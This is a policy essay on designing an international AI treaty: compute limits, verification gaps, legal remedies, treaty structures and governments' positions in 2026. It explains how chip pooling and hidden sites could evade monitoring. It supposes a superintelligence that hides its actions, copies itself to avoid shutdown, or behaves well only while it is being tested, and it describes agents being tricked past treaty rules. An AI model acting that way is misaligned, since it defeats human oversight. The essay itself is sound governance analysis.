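The limit of 16 chips makes sense only together with the thresholds for training. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the short number format that developers often use for training. Real training runs leave chips idle part of the time, so suppose that each chip achieves half of that:

16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

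At that speed, the chips take just over a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

A small unmonitored site can therefore easily cross the lower threshold unnoticed, so enforcing the duty to report such runs depends on developers being honest or on someone informing on them. The ban threshold is harder to cross in secret. Reaching it would take such a site two years, which is a long time to hide a project, and the methods would be out of date by the end. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that groups of 16 chips would be hard to find, but think the limit might have to fall to eight.

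The timetable for finding chips leaves a larger gap. Authorities would aim to find all groups above 1,000 chips by day 10 and all those above 100 by day 100. Someone who concealed 900 chips could reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 13 days. If authorities found the site on day 100, it could have done nearly eight times that amount.

Owners could also pool small sites. The draft counts chips as one group if they are networked to do a job together, so pooling is illegal, but each site looks innocent on its own. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the example of a training run split between 20 data centres and supposes that this costs 30% more than a run in one place. A government that wanted to cheat could easily pay that. With the same penalty, these are the numbers for a run that lasts 30 days:

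| Training run | Sites of 16 chips | Total chips | Cost of chips at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the ban line | 32 | About 500 | $16 million |
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of M | About 940 | About 15,000 | $470 million |

The larger run would need less than a sixth of the lowest estimate of smuggled chips. The penalty for using hundreds of tiny sites would probably be well above 30%, because they would have to exchange data over ordinary internet connections. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research showing that large-scale training can work with about a hundredth of the connection speed it once needed. The paper compares pooling to money launderers splitting a large deposit into small ones to avoid bank reports, and warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

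It also reports the most sceptical view, from a critic named Mueller, who regards AI computing as ordinary distributed computing. He thinks governing it would require control over all distributed computing, which is unrealistic at best. He may eventually be right, but today most of the world's AI computing power is in a few large data centres. Inspectors can make large violations slower and more expensive even if they miss some small ones.

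In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who also worked on the institute's draft, suggests several defences against pooling. A treaty could limit the memory at unmonitored sites, internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of traffic, and intelligence services could search for the people involved. Lowering the limit to eight chips would help less than it seems to, because a cheater would need twice as many sites but no more chips, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller targets.

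### How better methods wear down a limit

The calculations so far assume that training methods stay the same. Sixteen chips running for a year perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the banned amount. Once methods become twice as efficient, a year on those chips can produce a model as good as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. A single chip could do the same once methods are about 32 times as efficient as they are now.

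Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. Barnett gives a range from threefold to sixtyfold. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better models. If the two multiply, the combined gain is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Their models used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP and public methods, so the figure may well be too low for leading companies.

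| Yearly gain in efficiency | Until 16 chips could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP in a year's run | Until one chip could |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 13 months | 5½ years |
| 3-fold | 8 months | 3 years |
| 6-fold | 5 months | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 10 months |

The middle column also shows how often the parties would have to halve a limit to keep it equally strict. At a threefold gain, it would be every eight months. They would also have to shrink the permitted group of chips from 16 to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. By then the treaty would cover many individuals' computers, and Scher and colleagues think monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible. The draft's chip rules will last only if its restrictions on research slow these gains.

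The gains may now be speeding up. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. On a fixed collection of text, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored 0.91 and the newest models score below 0.8. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since been falling by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. At the new rate, an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 takes about six months.

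If the parties had planned a yearly review because they expected the loss to fall by 0.022 between meetings, they would now have to meet about every seven weeks, since at the new rate the loss falls that far in 0.022 ÷ 0.156 = 0.14 years. Under the draft, review conferences take place every three years. The director-general can lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China accept it.

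The seven-week figure is probably too pessimistic for a treaty with a compute cap, because loss also falls when a company uses more compute, which the cap would prevent. LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. If so, loss may soon fall more slowly. But even one sudden jump is dangerous under a fixed limit, because the limit would be too high as soon as the new methods came into use.

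OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies use loss itself to set common limits, which they would not pass until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. This would avoid part of the erosion problem, because a better method lowers a model's loss and so brings it closer to the limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. According to his figures, reported in Chinese by IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

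The institute's draft counts reinforcement learning as training, so its compute cap would at least include the second stage. But according to Kaplan's post, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. Hawley and Blumenthal's threshold for "advanced" AI, which looked high in 2025, would not cover these models.

Kaplan would combine several kinds of evidence, including tests of finished models, tests of whether those models can evade monitoring, and audits done inside the companies by outsiders. A treaty could do this and also lower its compute limit automatically, say by a factor of three each year, unless the parties voted to keep it. If they deadlocked, the treaty would stay about as strict as before instead of steadily weakening.

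### Models that already exist

A compute limit doesn't control a model that somebody has already trained. According to Barnett, training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips are enough to run it. The largest models that anyone can download take up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A government could delete a dangerous model in front of inspectors and secretly keep a copy, and even a government that had deleted every copy could not prove it.

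Withdrawing a licence for general AI is therefore reliable only if the developer has kept the model secure from the start. Inspectors might also one day have to watch how people *use* chips, including at small sites. Barnett thinks this could be prohibitively difficult, especially with models that can do AI research. Such models would also weaken the checks on researchers. Officials can interview 5,000 people, but a company could run many thousands of copies of a research model, and the copies would not change jobs or seek asylum as human researchers might.

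### Remedies

Under international law, a state isn't automatically responsible for a private company's illegal training run. It is responsible if it ordered the run or broke its own duty to prevent it, and it must then stop the breach and repair the damage. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that had damaged British warships and killed 44 sailors. The court did not establish who had laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and had given no warning. The same reasoning could apply to a government that knew about a hidden data centre. But Albania didn't pay compensation until the 1990s, which shows how weak this remedy is when speed matters.

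Speed matters most when enforcing limits on training. Under the draft, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. A site with 10,000 chips can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day, so it could complete four forbidden runs before the explanation was due. The treaty should let inspectors stop the chips before the dispute is settled, with compensation for the owner if the suspicion was wrong. The draft allows for devices that would disable chips remotely, but Scher and colleagues estimate that secure on-chip controls are still two to five years away.

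Sanctions work more slowly, so they are better at deterring a breach than at interrupting one. An injured state can also suspend some of its own obligations towards the offender, as long as its response is proportionate and doesn't involve force. For example, it could stop supplying chips under a trade agreement. This would hurt a country that imports its chips far more than one that makes its own.

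National criminal law applies to the individuals who do the work. It is most useful against companies and individuals acting without their government's approval, because a state is unlikely to prosecute engineers for carrying out its own secret programme. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The International Criminal Court would be the obvious place to prosecute it, but neither the United States nor China is a member.

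As a last resort, the draft would let any party use force if it had credible evidence of forbidden work, even in a country outside the treaty. That party would have to publish its reasons and stop when the threat was over. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025 as precedents.

These precedents show that states sometimes use force to stop a weapons programme, but not that doing so is lawful. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is neither. Parties can agree to tolerate such strikes against one another, but they can't consent on behalf of a country that never signed, and the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

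Force would also be hardest to use against the United States and China, where it would matter most. The executive council decides by consensus, so neither country could lose a vote on whether it had broken the treaty. If one cheated, the other's remaining options under the treaty would be sanctions or attacking a nuclear power on its own judgement. Even a successful strike would destroy only the chips. The researchers would probably still know their methods, and a finished model could already be elsewhere.

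### Whether law can bind a superintelligence

All of these remedies work on people and governments, who have something to lose. In a simple model of deterrence, breaking a rule is unattractive if

*p* × *L* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of punishment, *L* is the loss it would cause and *G* is the gain from the breach. Lawmakers usually respond to a low *p* by raising *L*. If a superintelligence could hide what it was doing and prevent people from switching it off, *p* would be close to zero, and no penalty that anyone wrote into a treaty would make much difference. Threatening to shut it down might even give it a reason to copy itself in secret. An early general system that still depended on its developer's data centres would be in a weaker position, so deterrence might affect it for a while.

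In *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (2022), Elias Carayannis and John Draper argued that superintelligence would be especially dangerous if it appeared in a world where war was still normal. A state might use it to seek global domination, or the superintelligence might make war on its own behalf. They proposed a universal peace treaty to end existing wars and prevent new ones, along with a convention on cyberweapons and AI, and hoped these measures would influence a superintelligence.

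Carayannis and Draper draw on "conforming instrumentalism", the theory that states join treaties partly out of self-interest and partly to conform to what others expect. They thought a peaceful legal order could influence the states developing superintelligence, and perhaps the superintelligence itself, particularly if it valued peace and this kind of conformity.

The proposal depends mostly on that condition. Developers who knew how to make a superintelligence value peace would already have solved much of the alignment problem. If they didn't know how, the treaty would give it no reason to start. Self-interest gives little reason to conform unless others can withhold something you need, and a superintelligence might need nothing from us. The UN Charter has also banned states from using force since 1945, and a machine that learned from the historical record would learn how often they have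 broken that ban. The proposal is stronger as advice to governments, because fewer wars would mean less pressure to build superintelligence as a weapon, regardless of how the treaty affected the machine.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building treaty compliance into AI agents. The agents would generally obey the state that deployed them but refuse any action that broke a designated treaty. For example, if two rival states agreed not to attack each other's power grids, an agent would refuse its own intelligence service's order to shut down the rival's power station. The rival would then have less need to monitor every operation, which governments rarely allow.

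The proposal would hold the deploying state responsible for what its AI agents did, through an updated reading of the existing rules on state responsibility, and would not treat the agents as legal persons. The agents would either interpret a treaty by the normal rules, under which its words have their ordinary meaning in light of its purpose, or follow the rulings of a special tribunal. One ruling could then correct thousands of agents at once, which no court can do with soldiers or spies.

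A state could still get round the agent's refusal by lying to it. It might tell the agent that the power station is a simulation, or divide the attack among ten agents so that each task looked harmless. The rival would also have to verify that the agent in use was the one it had examined, and not a copy with the treaty training removed. That again requires access to military computers, so the proposal reduces the need for inspection less than it appears to. It also doesn't cover agents deployed by companies or criminals.

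The article itself makes the idea conditional on solving several technical, legal and political problems. For agents like today's, a treaty could begin with a few clear prohibitions and have both sides try to trick the agents into breaking them. Such trials would be much weaker evidence of how a superintelligence would behave, because it might recognise a trial and obey the treaty only until the trial was over.

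## Choosing the legal instrument and the parties

These checks and remedies bind only states that agree to them, so drafters need a legal form that the necessary states will join. Which states are necessary depends on the tier. A rule on armed drones does some good with 50 parties, but a single state outside a ban on superintelligence could defeat it.

### Three possible structures

States could put all three tiers into one treaty, with a schedule of duties for each. They could instead agree on a framework convention, which sets up institutions and general aims, and add a protocol for each tier later. Or they could negotiate three separate treaties.

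A framework lets a state join without accepting every duty. For example, a state can join the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons by accepting any two of its protocols. But protocols can take a long time to come into force. States adopted the World Health Organization's tobacco convention in 2003, and its first protocol, on smuggling, took effect in 2018. At that pace, an AI convention adopted in 2028 would have its first protocol in force in 2043. The ozone treaties took much less time. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on any chemical, but states added the Montreal Protocol two years later, and its limits took effect in 1989.

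Separate treaties allow states to settle the easy subjects first, as they did with the notification of nuclear accidents after Chernobyl. But they also duplicate work. Two inspectorates might visit the same data centre, one to check a licence for general AI and the other to look for banned training runs.

Protocols and separate treaties also leave a gap when a system moves up a tier. Suppose a country accepts the rules on general AI but not those on superintelligence. Its leading developer then improves M, the invented general model, until examiners move it from Class 2 to Class 3. If each text covers only its own class, the country's duties end just as the system becomes more dangerous. One sentence prevents this:

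> This Protocol applies to Class 2 systems and to every system in a higher class.

A single treaty doesn't need that sentence, because each party has accepted all the schedules. But the treaty can't open for signature until negotiators have settled its most disputed part.

Two instruments would probably work better than one or three. General AI and superintelligence belong in one treaty with graded schedules, because the rules for both depend on access to the same chips, data centres and researchers. Narrow AI belongs in a separate instrument, because most rules on it don't need that access and states are already negotiating them elsewhere.

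### The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best-known treaty with graded schedules. Its duties become lighter as a chemical's peaceful uses increase.

| Class | Example | Limits and checks | Trade with states outside the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Each state may hold at most one tonne of all these chemicals together, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks | Banned |
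| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Plants declare production above one tonne a year; inspections start above 10 tonnes | Banned since 2000 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes; inspections start above 200 tonnes | Allowed if the buyer's government certifies a peaceful use |
| On no schedule | Chlorine | No routine checks | Allowed |

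Water companies and factories use too much chlorine for inspectors to track it all, but the Chemical Weapons Convention still bans its use as a weapon. The ban depends on a chemical's intended purpose, a test lawyers call the general-purpose criterion. The treaty's schedules of listed chemicals determine who must file declarations and receive inspectors. Syria therefore broke the treaty when its air force dropped chlorine on towns, and the Novichok attack in Salisbury in 2018 was a forbidden use of a chemical weapon even though the parties didn't list Novichoks until 2019.

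An AI treaty needs the same division of labour, because any list of dangerous models or skills will soon be out of date. But drafters can't copy the criterion word for word, because it turns on intention. A developer who builds an uncontrollable system while trying to cure cancer has a peaceful purpose and would escape the ban. For AI, the general clause has to apply whatever the developer intended:

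> A system not listed in any class belongs to Class 2 if it has a capability listed in Annex A, whatever its developer's purpose.

The deeper flaw in the analogy is that usefulness and danger tend to rise together in AI, so the systems in the top class would be the ones that companies and armies wanted most. The chemical schedules were acceptable because the strictest limits applied to substances like sarin, which has almost no civilian use, so governments gave up little by agreeing to them.

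An exemption for small quantities also works better for chemicals than for AI models. A laboratory may make up to 100 grams a year of a Schedule 1 chemical, such as sarin, for medical research without declaring it. That amount does not grow once it is made, whereas a single copy of a small model can be copied a thousand times within a day.

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can change its schedules without a new treaty. If the executive council recommends a change and no state objects within 90 days, the change binds everyone 180 days after the parties are notified. If a state objects, the full conference of the parties decides. The Novichok listing took about 20 months from the first proposal, in October 2018, to its entry into force in June 2020. If AI training methods improve threefold a year, a compute limit that was right when proposed would be about six times too high when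 it took effect 20 months later.

### The adjustments of the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol has a stronger procedure, which let its parties tighten limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, without ratifying the changes. In 1987 the parties agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they decided that rich countries would stop using them by 2000, and in 1992 they brought that date forward to 1996.

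They did this through "adjustments", which can tighten the limits on any substance the treaty already covers. The parties first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every party after six months, including those that voted against it. The parties have always reached consensus, but the possibility of a vote makes it harder for one government to hold out.

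Adding a new substance to the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In 2016 the parties had to use one to bring in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the gases that had replaced CFCs in refrigerators. An AI treaty should therefore define what it covers broadly at the start and leave the numerical limits to later adjustments. If it covers only the compute used in training, the parties could lower that limit by a vote but would need years of ratifications to cover the compute that runs automated researchers.

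Even adjustments would be slow for AI. Under the protocol, parties must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting that decides on it, and the decision takes effect six months after they are notified. The process takes at least a year, by which time a compute limit could be three times too high. An automatic yearly reduction would avoid the delay, and parties could reserve adjustments for surprises.

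The voting rule is also hard to apply to AI. If an AI treaty required a majority of the states with leading developers, and only the United States and China had them, each would have a veto. Counting chip-making countries in the same group would weaken that veto, but the United States and China might both reject the change.

The Montreal Protocol also succeeded for reasons unrelated to its drafting. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, but nobody has a substitute for general intelligence that offers the same benefits without the danger. A tonne of a given CFC does the same damage every year, whereas the same amount of training compute produces more capable AI each year. Cheating on CFCs let a factory make foam slightly more cheaply, while cheating on AI could give a state a lasting military advantage. CFC violations could also be detected by measuring the atmosphere, which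 would not reveal a secret training run. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC, and they later traced much of it to eastern China.

### Who has to join

Common rules on the use of narrow AI work with any number of parties, because each new member protects its own residents and makes trade a little simpler. Wide membership matters more for rules on autonomous weapons and biological design tools.

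Rules for general AI depend on six states. The United States and China have the leading developers, while Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan provide the factories, machines, memory and materials needed for the most advanced chips. If all six took part, the treaty could cover almost every leading model and new advanced chip. The European Union could also put pressure on companies, since they want to sell there.

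Taiwan poses a legal problem because it isn't a member of the UN and China objects when others treat it as a state. Nevertheless, China and Taiwan both sit on the commission that manages tuna in the western Pacific, where Taiwan takes part as a "fishing entity". An AI treaty could admit Taiwan as a chip-producing entity if China accepted a similar formula again.

A ban on superintelligence could start with the same six parties, but they wouldn't be enough for long. Suppose training the first superintelligence would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods. An H100 chip achieves about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so a 100-day run would need roughly 116,000 chips, costing about $3.6 billion at 2025 prices. Few governments or companies could do that secretly. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, it will be 81 times lower after four years, and a 100-day run will need about 1,400 chips,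 costing $45 million. Nearly any government and some criminals could afford that. The assumed starting point may be badly wrong, but a different one would only change when too many states become capable for six parties to be enough.

The clause on entry into force should follow from the choice of parties. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can't take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. It is still not in force after 30 years because several of them, including the United States and China, never have. The Montreal Protocol needed only 11 ratifications, as long as those states accounted for at least two thirds of the world's consumption of the ozone-depleting gases it controls. An AI treaty could set a similar threshold for computing capacity, but the United States alone probably has more than two thirds of it, so the clause would have to name China as well.

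States outside the treaty need a reason to join. The chemical treaty and the Montreal Protocol on ozone both restricted trade with non-members, and the Montreal Protocol also gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and money to replace their equipment. Members of an AI treaty could sell advanced chips only to one another. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes in *Statement* (2026) that every country should exclude companies from its market if they can't meet basic safety requirements. Neither measure would put much pressure on China, which increasingly makes its own chips and models.

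### The UN or a coalition

Negotiating through the UN lets every state take part, which suits a danger that crosses borders. The General Assembly can also start negotiations by majority vote, so one reluctant power can't stop them, though it can refuse to join the resulting treaty. In 2017, 122 states at a UN conference voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. It took effect in 2021, and no state that has nuclear weapons has joined. A superintelligence ban adopted in the same way might bind states such as Ireland and Fiji without restricting any leading AI company.

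The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft instead begins with a coalition led by the United States and China. This brings in the states capable of breaking the ban first, and two governments can usually agree on a text faster than 193. But other states might not consent, because they would have to accept inspectors, research bans and possibly air strikes under rules that two rivals could change between themselves. India, which has a large technology industry, may object as it did to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it never signed because the treaty allowed five states to have nuclear weapons and forbade them to everyone else.

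That treaty is nevertheless a useful model for combining the two routes. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Other states won changes, including a promise of help with civilian nuclear power, and the General Assembly endorsed the text in 1968. About 190 states eventually joined, although France and China waited until 1992. Negotiators of an AI treaty couldn't wait 24 years for two capable states to join, but they could follow the same order, starting with a bargain between the great powers and then negotiating with other states, which would get something in return.

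The Security Council offers a quicker route than negotiating a treaty. In 2004 its Resolution 1540 required every state to prevent private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, whether or not the state had joined the treaties on them. A similar resolution could oblige all states to stop companies from building superintelligence. It would need nine votes out of 15 and no veto from the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France). According to Aguirre's statement, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Council in September 2026 and asked for international cooperation and common testing standards. But smaller states may resent laws made by 15 governments, and a permanent member that broke the rule could veto any action against itself.

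### Where governments stand

The widest recent agreement on advanced AI is a short political statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It was published on 21 September with signatures from leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The signatories asked companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access, and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

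The last request comes close to a tiered regime, but the signatories didn't name any tiers. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement isn't binding and specifies no thresholds. The statement doesn't propose a slowdown either, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. This vagueness made the statement easy to sign. It also leaves some risks unaddressed, because a duty to test before deployment wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

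WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported the idea of an institution. But the countries that hadn't signed matter more than his support. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among them. The Netherlands was the only signatory among the six countries that matter most for chips and AI developers.

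Donald Trump opposes more than the "globalist scheme" he rejected at the General Assembly. The Jakarta Post reports that two days before the statement came out, he vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes him as writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. His vice president, JD Vance, has sounded more worried. Miotti quotes him telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". That appeal isn't a policy, but a future negotiator could remind the administration of it.

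China's leaders speak more favourably of global rules. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping's belief that AI will "always remain under human control". It also quotes a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who responded to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by complaining that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt global governance. In 2025 China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, based in Shanghai. None of this commits China to limits on its own developers, and its government may suspect that American calls for restraint are meant to preserve an American lead.

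Economic officials from the two powers met on 20 September and discussed a channel for AI concerns, The Jakarta Post reports. They also promised further talks on safety, according to The Straits Times. These talks are in addition to the two powers' narrow deal on AI incidents. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi also affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That understanding did not have to define general AI or superintelligence, because it concerned one decision that nobody should hand over to any machine.

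Britain has moved furthest since September. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs on 30 November that AI was approaching a "tipping point" at which it might improve itself without human direction. He wants the G20, the group of the largest economies, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" while Britain chairs it in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims:

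- people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The G20 is a good choice of forum because all six absentees in The Jakarta Post's list are members, but Taiwan and the Netherlands are not. Its declarations require consensus and aren't legally binding, so the United States could weaken the compact or refuse to sign it.

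Time is a further difficulty. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports Burnham's admission that the world couldn't wait for the summit in November 2027. Britain's minister for AI, Narayan (2026), had told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* about tests showing that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Even if the length kept doubling only every five months, models would manage tasks about five times as long by the time the leaders meet.

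Sorted by tier, the governments' positions are as follows:

| | Uses of narrow AI | The most capable general models | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed the Council of Europe convention; wants only optional guidelines on autonomous weapons | Rejects international control; talks to China about safety | No support for a treaty |
| China | Hasn't signed the convention | Favours global governance in general terms | Insists on human control; no commitment to a ban |
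| Britain | Signed the convention | Wants a G20 compact on control, openness and outside checks | Refuses to back a ban |
| Signatories of the September statement | Positions vary | Want testing, incident reports and perhaps a new institution | Not mentioned |

Support is strongest in the middle column, for testing and reporting.

### The two bills and the duty to negotiate

The campaign for a superintelligence ban has so far produced bills instead of treaties. Alex Sobel introduced the British one on 8 September 2026, and its backers hope that a ban at home would lead to an international one. Section 32 of ControlAI's draft would require the minister to seek an agreement that bans superintelligence worldwide, restricts precursors and provides for inspection. The agreement should let other states join later and allow the parties to take measures "to induce the accession of non-parties", which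 could range from aid to sanctions.

Section 33 would also require the minister to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting in each half of the year and to work with the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The minister would report to Parliament each year on the talks. The first report would set out Britain's negotiating aims and the forums it might use. The draft doesn't name China, although a ban without China would be of little use. Talks with China would fall under "such other states" as the minister thinks appropriate.

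These duties require only effort, because no law can make other countries agree. A minister could comply by holding two fruitless meetings a year. The nuclear-weapon states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith, and more than 50 years later they still have thousands of warheads. But the British draft depends heavily on other countries' agreement, because section 38 exempts work done wholly outside the United Kingdom. A developer could move its whole project to another country, where only a treaty could restrict it.

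The American bill also seeks international agreement. Mondaq describes both proposals as attempts to secure "international alignment", and Miotti says Sanders and Casar want to work towards a worldwide ban. The president conducts diplomacy and often treats instructions from Congress about it as advice, so such an instruction would carry less weight than it seems to. Trump would be negotiating, at least until January 2029.

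Neither bill is close to becoming law. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support Sobel's. The government replied that the bill wasn't the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government was "exploring" narrower, targeted action on national security. Backbench bills rarely pass without the government's help, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that Sobel's would stall.

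MPs probably did not debate Sobel's bill on Friday 13 November, when its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, was due. Bills like Sobel's usually sit low on a Friday's list, and if time runs out, a single MP can block one by shouting "object". Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate six days later as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, which implies that there was no debate on the bill on the 13th. Lake, a Welsh nationalist MP, asked the government to use its G20 presidency to lead cooperation on "runaway machine intelligence". His phrase adds another undefined term, though it emphasises the loss of control that people fear.

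Landes (2026) reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both versions of the Sanders and Casar bill are in committee in the US Congress and that Democrats won both chambers in November. The bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump could then veto them, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Ratifying a treaty takes two thirds of the senators present, so it would need Republican votes too. The signatories of the 2025 call for a prohibition suggest that some of those votes might be available. According to Miotti, they included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama.

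### Whether separate tiers make agreement easier

Advocates of a separate ban expect states to sign it more readily because it would require less of them. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argues for a law aimed specifically at the most powerful systems, so that companies focus on more valuable kinds of AI. The coalition from Bannon to Rice seems very unlikely to back a plan to license every large model.

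But governments would soon find that the existing drafts also restrict ordinary general models. India's negotiators would ask how a ban would affect the data centres their country is planning, and a truthful answer would restart the argument that the separate tier was meant to avoid.

The tiers also give reluctant governments something to dispute. When a member of the House of Lords asked in January 2026 how Britain would regulate superintelligence, the minister began by saying that its definition and feasibility were debated, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Supporters of action also disagree among themselves. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* quotes a letter from Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, who wants a treaty for the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence", whereas Sobel wants to make developing it a crime.

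Unclear definitions don't always prevent a treaty. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, though states have never agreed where space begins. The treaty still works because satellites fly well above any plausible boundary, and few businesses depend on its exact height. Unclear definitions would be a bigger problem in an AI treaty, because the most valuable models would be right at the border between general AI and superintelligence.

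Terrorism is a closer parallel. India proposed a comprehensive UN convention against it in 1996, and states are still arguing over the definition, mainly whether it should cover armed struggle against occupation and the acts of national armies. But they have agreed on separate treaties against hijacking, hostage-taking, bombings and the financing of attacks. Each deals with conduct that a court can recognise, so states could make hijacking a crime without first defining terrorism.

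An AI treaty could likewise set different rules for different activities. States would notify one another of serious incidents, report training runs above a compute limit, and forbid AI to train its successor without human approval. Some agreement is forming on the last rule. Burnham calls self-improving AI the tipping point, Aguirre wants every country to halt its development, and ControlAI's draft would make automated AI research a crime.

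The drawback of limiting self-improvement is that the limits would affect companies immediately. In the transcript published in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham reads out a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute warns that AI companies are now using AI to build their next models. Trump is more likely to accept a ban on superintelligence, especially if it is defined too loosely to have any effect, than limits that slow American companies this year. Negotiators who want an effective rule will probably have to begin with incident reports, which both the United States and China have shown some willingness to discuss, and add the limits on self-improvement when an accident or a change of government makes them possible.
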